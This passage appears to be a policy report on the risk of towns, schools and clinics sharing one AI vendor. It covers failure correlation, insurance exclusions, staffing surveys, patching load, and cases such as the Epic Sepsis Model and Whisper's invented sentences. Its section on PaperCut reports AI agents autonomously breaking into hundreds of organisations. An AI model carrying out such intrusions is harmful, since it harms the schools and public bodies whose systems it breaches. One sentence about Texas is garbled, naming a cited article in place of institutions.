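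With β at 0.1, all 1,000 institutions fail together in one year out of 1,000, and in other years about nine fail separately. The average is still ten failures a year, and the standard deviation is again about 32 because β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare. But a very different pattern can have the same average and standard deviation. In a beta-binomial model (unrelated to the beta factor), the level of risk rises and falls for all institutions together. About 65% of years then have no failures and about 6% have more than 50, but all 1,000 practically never fail in the same year. An emergency planner would want to know which pattern applies, but could not determine that from the average and the correlation.

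The beta factor also shows how little protection a spare can add. If two pumps fail independently, each 1% of the time, both are out of action once in 10,000 times. With β at 0.1, both are out slightly more than once in 1,000 times, and adding a third pump barely lowers the chance that all of them fail together. A backup transcription app can likewise give a clinic little extra protection if it runs on the same model as the first.

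A fault at a shared supplier is a common-cause failure in this strict sense only if it takes down most customers. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed nearly every machine it reached, but the Kaseya attack harmed less than 0.2% of the businesses within its reach, which for 1,000 institutions would be one or two. An estimate of β for an AI vendor should count only the events that take down most customers. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of maintenance records, but AI vendors have existed for only a few years. Even a long run without a mass failure wouldn't rule out a common cause, because a rare one would produce the same record.

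### When there are too few people to help

Suppose that technicians and other responders can help 50 out of 1,000 institutions at once, and assume, cautiously, that all of a year's failures happen in the same week. If the institutions run separate systems that fail independently, and maintain them less well than a specialist would, each might have a 3% chance of failing in a given year. An average of 30 would then fail each year, and more than 50 would fail only about once in 4,000 years, so institutions would almost never have to wait for help. If they all shared one safer vendor, each institution's risk would fall to 1% and the average to ten failures a year. But in one year out of 100, all 1,000 would fail together and 950 of them would have to wait.

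Sharing therefore prevents an average of 20 failures a year but leaves 9.5 institutions a year (1% of 950) without prompt help. If a failure that gets prompt help causes one unit of harm and waiting adds w units, the average yearly harm is 30 units with separate systems and 10 + 9.5w with a shared vendor. These are equal when w is about 2.1, so the shared vendor is better if waiting adds less than about twice the harm of a failure that gets prompt help.

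A school that loses its essay-feedback tool can have teachers mark by hand for a fortnight with little harm, so it should share a vendor. A clinic that cannot read its patients' medication lists may get through a morning, but a week without them could do far more than twice as much harm. Outages also tend to do more harm when they hit everyone at once, because the neighbouring clinic that would normally take urgent patients is down too.

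The argument is weaker for faults the vendor can repair centrally, since nobody has to wait for a technician as Leonardtown did. But someone at each clinic still has to find any wrong notes, which the vendor cannot do remotely.

Dividing the institutions equally among several vendors is an intermediate option. The table assumes that the vendors are equally safe, that they fail independently, and that a vendor's failure takes down all its customers.

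| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that more than 50 fail in a year | Average number waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems, 3% risk each | 30 | 1 in 4,000 | almost none |
| One vendor, 1% risk | 10 | 1 in 100 | 9.5 |
| Two vendors, 1% each | 10 | 2 in 100 | 9.0 |
| Three vendors, 1% each | 10 | 3 in 100 | 8.5 |
| Ten vendors, 1% each | 10 | 1 in 10 | 5.2 |
| Twenty vendors, 1% each | 10 | 1 in 60 | 0.9 |

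A second vendor hardly helps, because 500 simultaneous failures overwhelm 50 responders almost as badly as 1,000 do. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) made the same point about operating systems in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*: "two is little better than one". With ten vendors, overloads are smaller but more frequent. With twenty, each has 50 customers, so responders fall short only if two vendors fail in the same week.

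A market may not be able to supply twenty independent vendors. Bradner (2004) noted that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three such systems. Buyers of AI have more choice, with eight developers offering the best quality for the price in April 2026. Even so, twenty vendors whose products were built on eight models would not fail independently, and small vendors might have a higher risk of failure than the 1% shown in the table.

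### What sharing prevents and what it makes worse

The 3% and 1% are made up, but there are good reasons to expect a gap of that kind. A large vendor can employ people to watch its systems at night, while a town with its own server depends on whoever has time to install updates. Kaseya's hosted customers, for instance, got their fix first. Schneier argued that one system secured by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert administrators. A uniform system also costs less to maintain and to train staff on, as Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* explains, and a small office could spend some of the savings on security. But a vendor with 1,000 customers is a more valuable target than a town with one server, so attackers will work harder to get in. The shared risk is lower only if better security more than makes up for this.

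The most careful comparison of the two approaches came out of a US Air Force plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Experts met in October 2007 to discuss the danger, and the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider wrote up their findings. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), published under Schneider's name, classifies attacks by who introduced the weakness.

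*Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes by the person who set the system up, such as leaving a default password in place. A monoculture helps against these attacks because specialists can work out one safe configuration and give it to everyone. If every machine is different, some are bound to be set up wrongly. The experts believed these attacks were the most common kind, but nobody gave them data to confirm it.

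*Technology attacks* exploit errors by the software's makers, such as the flaw in MOVEit. A monoculture makes these attacks worse, and they are the kind that diversity stops. Attackers will turn to them once the easy configuration mistakes are gone. The report's remedy was to keep the common software but automatically scramble its internal layout on each machine, as Windows Vista did. That protection depends on chance, and it typically turns a break-in into a crash, which still disrupts an organisation that needs its computers running.

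*Trust attacks* exploit one system's misplaced trust in another, and diversity can make them worse. If the computers in an office trust one another, an attacker needs to break into only one of them, and a mix of systems offers more weaknesses to choose from. The Canvas breach also began with misplaced trust, because a free account gave access to paying schools' data. The remedy is to give each system only the access it needs.

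*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity is "a very sensible defense". The monoculture part carries over easily to AI, because a vendor can give every town the same well-tested settings. Automatic diversity is harder to apply, because it works by randomizing each copy of a program, and a hosted model has no separate copies. The paper's analysis also doesn't cover bad updates, which reach even the best-configured customers.

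### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Insurance works by pooling risk. If each failure costs $100,000, claims from the 1,000 institutions average $1 million a year. When failures are independent, a reserve of $2 million is enough for nearly every year, and the reserve needed per customer shrinks as the insurer signs up more of them. If all the customers share one vendor and fail together, the insurer needs $100 million, and each new customer adds $100,000 to that reserve. As N grows, the variance of the average loss per customer falls towards zero if ρ is 0, but otherwise it never falls below ρp(1 − p), with losses measured in units of one claim.

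Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation among the computers inside one firm from correlation across the firms that an insurer covers. High correlation within a firm makes it want insurance more, since losing every computer at once is harder to absorb than losing a few. High correlation across firms raises the premium, because the insurer has to hold more money in reserve. A dishonest employee can damage many systems at one firm without affecting other firms, so that risk is insurable. Worms such as MS-Blaster, which infected Windows machines worldwide, are much harder to insure against. Böhme and Kataria used simulations to find when an insurance market could exist, and estimated the correlations from networks of decoy computers that record attacks. A shared AI vendor can combine low correlation within each institution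 with high correlation across institutions, which weakens demand for insurance and raises its price. A town that uses AI only to draft minutes would lose little in a failure and so has little reason to buy cover, while its insurer could face the same claim from every other customer.

Insurers were limiting their exposure to shared failures before generative AI became common. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes policies that classify every computer incident as either local or widespread. Local incidents get the normal terms, while those that spread through widely used software or a large cloud provider can have a separate payment limit and leave the customer with a different share of the loss. Chubb's examples include the SolarWinds attack and a 2020 cloud outage in Virginia.

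Public bodies often buy insurance in groups, and a shared limit can run out when many members claim at once. Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Cyber Liability Insurance Overview* (2025) describes a programme in which over 8,000 public members share one limit of $75 million a year. Washington could claim up to $2 million, and 38 claims of that size would exhaust the limit. If all 8,000 members claimed, there would be less than $9,400 for each. The state called this a risk and bought $4 million of extra cover for itself alone, which few towns could afford to do. Even that policy offers little protection against a shared vendor's failure. It adds $2 million for interruptions caused by a failure of the state's own systems, but only $100,000 when a supplier's system fails without a security breach. A separate policy for the state's small agencies paid up to $1 million per member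 and $5 million in total, according to the *Small Agency Cyber Liability Insurance Overview* (2025), so five full claims would exhaust it.

#### AI exclusions since 2025

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which reports the interview, adds that Chubb excludes "widespread" AI incidents. Hurricane insurers can spread their customers over several regions, but that works poorly for AI because one model's flaw can cause losses across industries and countries at the same time. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned of this in a white paper, which Bolivar summarises in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

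Many insurers have sought the right to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, made AI exclusions available for general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation-type claims "arising out of" generative AI, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AIG obtained approval but said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. By November the exclusions were spreading through liability policies and most customers had not checked theirs, according to Lucas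 (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

Correlation is only one reason insurers are retreating. Allen also points out that AI errors have no stable average loss, having cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to $1.5 billion, and that insurers do not know how their customers use AI. This lack of knowledge also makes correlation harder to price. Clinics often do not know which model their software runs on, and an insurer that does not know either cannot tell whether it has 1,000 separate risks or one large one.

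Specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, with limits of up to $25–50 million per customer, but small institutions are not their typical customers. AXA XL's AI cover, for example, applies to companies that develop or deploy their own models but not to users of someone else's service. Anthropic, a model developer, told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

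The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to Allen, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, such as one chatbot's bad advice to one customer. The cyber market is less reassuring about shared failures. After that market had grown for two decades, Chubb still set a separate limit for them, and a $75 million ceiling still applied to 8,000 public bodies.

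Governments have previously helped cover losses that were too closely linked for private insurers. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993. Allen proposes a similar federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. He concedes that the nuclear version would need redesigning, because reactor locations are known, whereas a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of scattered organisations with no common regulator. Before paying, the government would have to establish that a clinic's loss and a school's loss came from the same model.

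## What towns, schools and clinics can and cannot check for themselves

At most small institutions, gathering evidence about the vendor's system is nobody's job. A town clerk can notice that an answer about permits is wrong. But few small institutions employ anyone with the skills to find out whether other towns are getting the same wrong answer, or whether an intruder has reached the server behind it. Some of the evidence exists only in the vendor's records.

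### Staff and money

The best figures are for school districts. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an American association of school technology leaders, drew 607 responses between January and March 2026. In it, 65% named too few security staff and the lack of a dedicated budget as barriers to better security, and 52% wanted their staff to have more skills. Only 16% saw no barriers. Most districts (66%) had enough people for routine work such as managing the network and installing software. And 72% were investing in monitoring to detect intruders, but someone still has to act on the alerts, including those that arrive after working hours.

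In CoSN's 2025 survey of 645 school technology leaders, 61% had no dedicated funding for security and paid for it out of general funds (THE Journal, *Majority of Districts Lack Dedicated Cybersecurity Funding*, 2025). Education Week reported in 2023 that 66% of districts had no full-time security employee and that 64% spent 5% or less of their IT budget on security. Many divided the work among several jobs or added it to one employee's other duties, and 23% paid an outside firm. These surveys probably overstate how well districts are staffed, because a district where the superintendent also looks after the computers is less likely to answer a questionnaire for technology leaders.

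The share of districts using AI in their operations rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, though part of the rise may come from the 2026 questionnaire, which listed more kinds of AI. The most common uses in 2026 were in security cameras and tools that monitor pupils' safety. That year, 56% of districts required vendors to supply information about the safety of their products. A quarter of the technology leaders had never heard the term "agentic AI", meaning AI that can act without constant human control, and only 36% could explain it. Leaders who do not know the term may not think to ask a vendor whether a product can change records or only draft text.

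There is less evidence about towns. The US Census Bureau counts about 19,500 incorporated places, and roughly three-quarters of them have fewer than 5,000 residents. Few places of that size can afford an IT department, let alone a security specialist, and Leonardtown had neither. Many state and local governments used to assess their own security each year in a questionnaire called the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. Recipients of federal security grants no longer have to complete it, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026), so data on local governments' security is likely to become scarcer.

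### Which hospitals use AI, and which ones check it

The best health care surveys cover hospitals but not independent clinics, which are usually smaller. The American Hospital Association surveys every US hospital about its information technology. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 nonfederal general hospitals responded, about half of the total. Three studies use these responses.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records system, up from 66% in 2023. This software estimates a risk or sorts patients, for example by predicting who will be readmitted. Of the hospitals using it, 80% used models from the company that supplied their records system, 52% used models from another company, and 50% had built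 some of their own. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers tools that write text, such as visit notes and draft messages. It reports that 31.5% of hospitals already used one within their records system and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Of those, monitors all or most models in use | Uses generative AI |
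|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 53% | 26.8% |
| Medium (100–399 beds) | 80% | 61% | 34.4% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 65% | 42.4% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% | 25.4% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% | 35.5% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 47% | 24.0% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% | 16.3% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% | 38.5% |
| All | 71% | 58% | 31.5% |

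Local evaluation means testing an AI tool on an institution's own data and cases. A model that predicted well at the hospitals where its maker trained it may do worse on a rural county's older patients, and the maker cannot see this without local data. By the brief's broadest measure, 82% of hospitals had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked at least a few for bias, and 79% had monitored at least a few after putting them into use. For all or most models, the shares were 71%, 57% and 58%, respectively. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and gives 58.1% for monitoring, which matches the stricter count.

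Another 18% of hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those hospitals would struggle to tell whether a fault announced by a developer affected them. All these answers are self-reported, and hospitals could count either a one-off spreadsheet or a permanent team as monitoring.

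Independent hospitals checked their predictive AI least. Of those that had it, only 41% had evaluated most of it for accuracy and 31% for bias, about half the rates among members of hospital systems, which at least have a head office that may employ a data analyst. They also relied heavily on suppliers: 82% used their records vendor's models, and only 23% built any themselves. Although independent hospitals were the least able to check AI, they were not yet the most exposed, because so few of them used it. Multiplying the shares in the table gives about 23% of all independent hospitals using predictive AI that they mostly did not monitor, or did not know whether they monitored, compared with about 33% of system members.

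That protection may not last, because it seems to depend more on suppliers than on caution. Huang and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar hospitals, belonging to a system raised the likelihood of using predictive AI by 27 percentage points and having a leading records vendor raised it by 21. Being in a metropolitan area added only 4. For generative AI, Everson and colleagues found that independence made almost no difference after adjusting for the records vendor and other characteristics. Among hospitals with records systems from Epic, the largest vendor, 48.8% used generative AI, compared with 3.0% of those with CPSI/Evident, which sells mainly to small and rural hospitals. If the smaller vendors add the same features, their customers could become exposed within a year or two without hiring anyone to check the results.

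Epic supplied records systems to 52.3% of the hospitals surveyed, and the same figures imply that about four-fifths of the early users of generative AI were Epic customers. These hospitals did not necessarily all use one model, but a fault in how Epic's system handles AI text could have reached most of them.

Everson and colleagues warn that some hospitals are adopting generative AI without complete safeguards. In 2024, among hospitals that had evaluated most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, 40.2% used generative AI and just as many planned to start within a year. Among hospitals that did none of these checks for most of their models, 28.2% already used it. The researchers expected half of hospitals to be using generative AI by the end of 2025, so the 2024 figures surely understate its use today.

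### Why patching has become harder

The person at a clinic who might have checked the AI's notes often also has to keep the clinic's software up to date. That job has grown quickly, even though it does not include patching an AI service that the vendor hosts.

When someone finds a security flaw, the software's maker normally publishes a notice and a fix that customers must install. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments, counted about 4,274 such disclosures in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. Rose thought the increase came from more people looking for flaws with the help of AI tools, not from software suddenly getting worse. He added that about 90% of the flaws are not practically exploitable. That leaves about 1,700 from October 2026 that might be,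 and someone has to work out whether any of them affects the town's own equipment.

The number of patches has grown even faster by another measure. Many software companies release fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. They fixed 998 flaws around that date in September 2026, compared with 96 a year earlier, according to a count by the security company ThreatDown reported in THE Journal's *Researchers Find AI Is Accelerating Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the problem, but Rose's figures also show an increase. Organisations were already slow to install patches before the increase, and the telecoms company Verizon found that 35% of flaws known to be under attack remained unpatched after 28 days in 2025.

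Customers cannot always control how quickly a flaw is fixed. Most of the new flaws are in commercial and open-source products that governments rely on, Rose said, and some of these products contain components made by others. OpenSSL, for example, is built into many applications and network devices to encrypt their connections. When its developers fix a flaw, each device's maker still has to release its own update. Until then, a town can do little except disconnect the device.

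#### PaperCut: two working days to install a fix

PaperCut's software tracks and charges for printing at schools and offices. On 27 August 2026, the company published an advisory about two serious flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. It also released emergency patches and confirmed that attackers were already using the flaws (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*).

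GreyNoise, a security company that studies attacks through a network of internet sensors, traced the attacks that followed. On the following Monday an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to develop a way in and broke into the first real victim in just under four hours. On Tuesday morning hundreds of AI agents started the main campaign. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. A school that received the advisory on Thursday afternoon had Friday and Monday to install the patch before the main campaign began.

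Education accounted for 204 of the servers, or 46%. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base and found no sign that the attacker was looking for schools. Another 25 servers belonged to IT providers and print resellers, 13 to libraries and archives, nine to government bodies and eight to health and social care organisations.

In the SolarWinds attack, most customers escaped further harm because spies had to work through each network by hand. AI agents now do part of that work, so an attacker has less reason to pass over a small school. In one campaign of 440 break-ins, agents collected login credentials in 280 and gained full control of only 12 victims' networks. Seven of those 12 victims were in education, and at one American high school the agents took seven minutes to gain full control. The attacker did not follow up on every break-in immediately, so the low total does not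 necessarily mean that the other victims had strong defences.

Ordinary precautions did help. A filter in front of one server stopped the agents, and PaperCut advised customers to restrict public internet access to their PaperCut servers. Print servers seldom need to be reachable from the internet, so an IT provider can restrict access in advance. This also protects against the next flaw and doesn't depend on anyone reading an advisory in time.

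#### PHP: taking the website down

On 21 October 2026 the FBI warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites rely on. It recommended that operators who could not update immediately take their sites offline. OpenAI said it had led a coalition to address PHP's vulnerabilities over the previous two months and that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did (ABC News, *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*, 2026). Some of the flaws were more than ten years old.

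Governments worked through the night. Britain warned that some limited services might go offline, Japan took parts of some government websites down, and Finland was still restoring missing content after its site came back. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, said that different software needed different patches, some organisations might still be waiting for theirs, and technicians had to test each patch.

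A town has to know whether its website uses PHP before it can follow the FBI's advice, and it needs someone who can update the site or switch it off that evening. A town had little to do if its web host installed the patch automatically, but it could have had nobody to call if a former employee had set up the site on a rented server.

Constant patching also causes interruptions. In November, the Center for Internet Security advised governments to treat outages as a "new normal". A Microsoft outage that month, which customers could not fix, had left many government organisations without email. Some also lost their shared files and Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, so staff could not tell one another what was wrong by either usual channel. Rose suggested that governments plan a backup means of communication, which even a three-person office can do with a printed list of phone numbers.

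### What shared help remains

A town without a specialist needs someone outside to call when a fix is urgent. In the United States it could turn to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. When one government reports a new threat, MS-ISAC alerts the others. The service used to be free, and more than 18,500 government bodies used it.

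MS-ISAC has lost all its federal funding. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut $10 million, about half the group's budget, in March 2025 and let the agreement that supplied the rest expire that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC now charges for membership, which it says includes threat alerts, help responding to and investigating incidents, and access to a 24-hour operations centre. Sixteen states have bought memberships that cover every level of government within their borders. Towns in other states have to buy their own, join a group that pays, or go without. The service relies on its members' reports, so each town that leaves makes it a little less useful to the others.

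The rules on using federal grants to pay for MS-ISAC's services have been confusing. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program began in 2021, and states must spend at least 80% of their grants on services for local governments, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). FEMA, the federal emergency agency, at first banned recipients from spending the grants on MS-ISAC's services. In July 2026 it clarified that they could buy individual services but could not pay a membership fee that bundles several services. But the Center for Internet Security's undated announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, describes membership as eligible too. A town clerk should therefore ask the state's grant office which rule applies before budgeting for the fee.

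The grants are also in doubt. State technology chiefs made restoring the programme their top request to Congress (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). Members of both chambers have introduced bills to fund it until 2033, but officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would restore MS-ISAC's federal funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026).

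CISA also has less help to give. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump and has scaled back its assistance to operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Its October strategy set out a yearlong review of what it can offer, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). In *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026), some election officials said the staffing cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

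States can fill part of the gap, and many have used the grants to extend their own security programmes to local governments. The help a small institution can get depends on its location and type. In Texas, the Regional Security Operations Center offers vulnerability scanning and help with incidents to colleges and state agencies in *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, which does not mention towns or school districts. A newer pilot, which the Center for Internet Security began with OpenAI in September, is meant to strengthen state and local governments' defences, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). It could give small governments skills they cannot hire, but it also makes them depend on a model developer for their security.

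These services mostly deal with intrusions, so a town would normally report wrong advice about a garden shed only to the product vendor.

### Who can check what

An institution can do some testing of its AI tools without a specialist. The town clerk could ask the assistant the same twenty questions with known answers every month, and again whenever the vendor announces an update. A doctor could compare some of the app's notes with recordings of the appointments, if patients have agreed to them. These checks would catch an obvious fault, such as an assistant that suddenly answers that every shed needs a permit.

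Small institutions are much less likely to catch a rare error than a common one. Suppose an update to a clinic's note-writing app puts a serious error into one visit note in 200, and the clinic carefully checks 20 notes a week. Its chance of finding at least one error in a given week is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To be 95% sure of finding one, it would have to check about 600 notes, which would take 30 weeks. Even then, a single bad note would not prove that the update caused the error, because the app presumably made occasional mistakes before.

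With enough notes, a specialist can compare error rates before and after an update, but only for one institution. The vendor can compare all its customers and knows exactly when it changed the product, but it may need the model developer's help to find the cause of the errors. In the table below, a specialist could be a managed service provider, a state security team, MS-ISAC or a hospital system's analyst, depending on the task.

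| Check | Who can do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List every product that uses AI, including new AI features in existing software | The institution | AI that its contractors use |
| Ask the vendor in writing which model and cloud host it uses, and ask for notice of changes | The institution | Later changes that the vendor does not announce |
| Repeat a fixed set of questions with known answers | The institution | Faults that those questions do not touch |
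| Compare a sample of outputs with the original recording or document | The institution | Rare errors |
| Work for a day without the tool, using phone numbers on paper | The institution | Problems that begin only after several days |
| Find out which systems the public internet can reach and whether an urgent patch applies to them | A specialist | Flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| Measure accuracy and bias on local patients or pupils | A specialist | Groups with too few cases to measure |
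| Limit what an AI agent may read, send or change | A specialist | Harm the agent can do within those limits |
| Look for signs of an intruder on the institution's own systems | A specialist | Intruders in the vendor's systems |
| Test an update on many kinds of customer before releasing it, and reverse it if it fails | Only the vendor | Uses the vendor did not expect |
| Identify every customer and every output that a fault affected | Only the vendor | Copies that customers have since edited or passed on |
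| Trace an error to the product's instructions, its fine-tuning or the underlying model | Only the vendor, with the model developer | Causes that arise only when several companies' contributions combine |
| Establish whose data an intruder took from a hosted service | Only the vendor | Data for which it kept no access records |

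## How one model's errors, updates and outages reach every user

An AI vendor can harm all its customers at once even if nobody attacks it. Its model may have made the same mistakes since the first day, an update may change how the model behaves, or the service may go down. A town or clinic notices an outage within minutes, but it can use a faulty model for years without finding out, because each mistake looks like an isolated error and some leave no visible trace.

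### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the records company Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn doctors early. It gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals turned it on. Many already had the software it came with, since 56% of hospitals and health systems used Epic at the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The formula gave each item in a patient's record a fixed weight, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, so any weakness in it reached every hospital that used the model.

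Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with patient outcomes at the university's own hospital, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. About one alert in 38 therefore gave doctors useful information that they had not already acted on.

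With those results, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would get about 180 alerts. About 22 would be correct, including five for patients whom doctors had been slow to treat. Staff would soon learn that most alerts were false, but they would get no sign that the software had missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors would diagnose most of those patients in the usual way, and if one died, nobody would have a reason to connect the death to the software.

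The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing records, which hospitals fill in differently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as one of its warning signs. A model built this way can do well in its maker's test by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

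Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and he did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Other hospitals' tests of the model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The shared formula therefore did not do equal harm everywhere, and a good result at one hospital was little guide to how the model would perform at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers the sepsis model and four other Epic tools, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and finds that they generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's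 own.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. These figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available. False alarms remained common, since 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of the remaining cases.

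The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally. The four health systems in the study had researchers who could do this, but a remote 25-bed hospital may have neither a data analyst nor enough sepsis cases to train the model well.

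Sharing a vendor also helped, because Epic's improved model had reached 731 hospitals by August 2025. But each customer had to make the change, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version then, four years after the Michigan study.

### Invented sentences and false accusations

Unlike risk scores, tools that write visit notes can add things nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. In about 1% of the recordings, it produced whole phrases or sentences that the speaker never said. Some described violence or medicines that do not exist. Long pauses seemed to make the problem worse. Many of the speakers had a speech disorder, so the rate may be different in an ordinary clinic.

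The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used Nabla's note-writing tool, which was built on Whisper. The company said it knew that the model could invent text and was working on the problem. The tool erased the original recordings for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in a note could not check it against the recording. An invented sentence is usually fluent and plausible, and a doctor who reads the note at the end of a long day may not remember whether the patient said it.

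A different kind of shared error reached schools in April 2023, when Turnitin, whose software checks student essays for copying, added a detector of AI-written text. Vanderbilt University said that Turnitin had switched the detector on for its customers with less than a day's notice and, at first, no way to turn it off. Turnitin put the rate of false alarms at about 1%. Vanderbilt calculated that, at that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, and it disabled the tool. A school that submits 500 essays a year would expect five false alarms, and its teachers would see them as unrelated disputes with individual pupils.

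Those pupils may have been non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination through seven other detectors, which on average classed 61% of them as AI-written. The detectors made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. A school with two recent immigrants in a class would struggle to find this pattern in its own records, even if every other school in the state had it.

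### When an update changes the model

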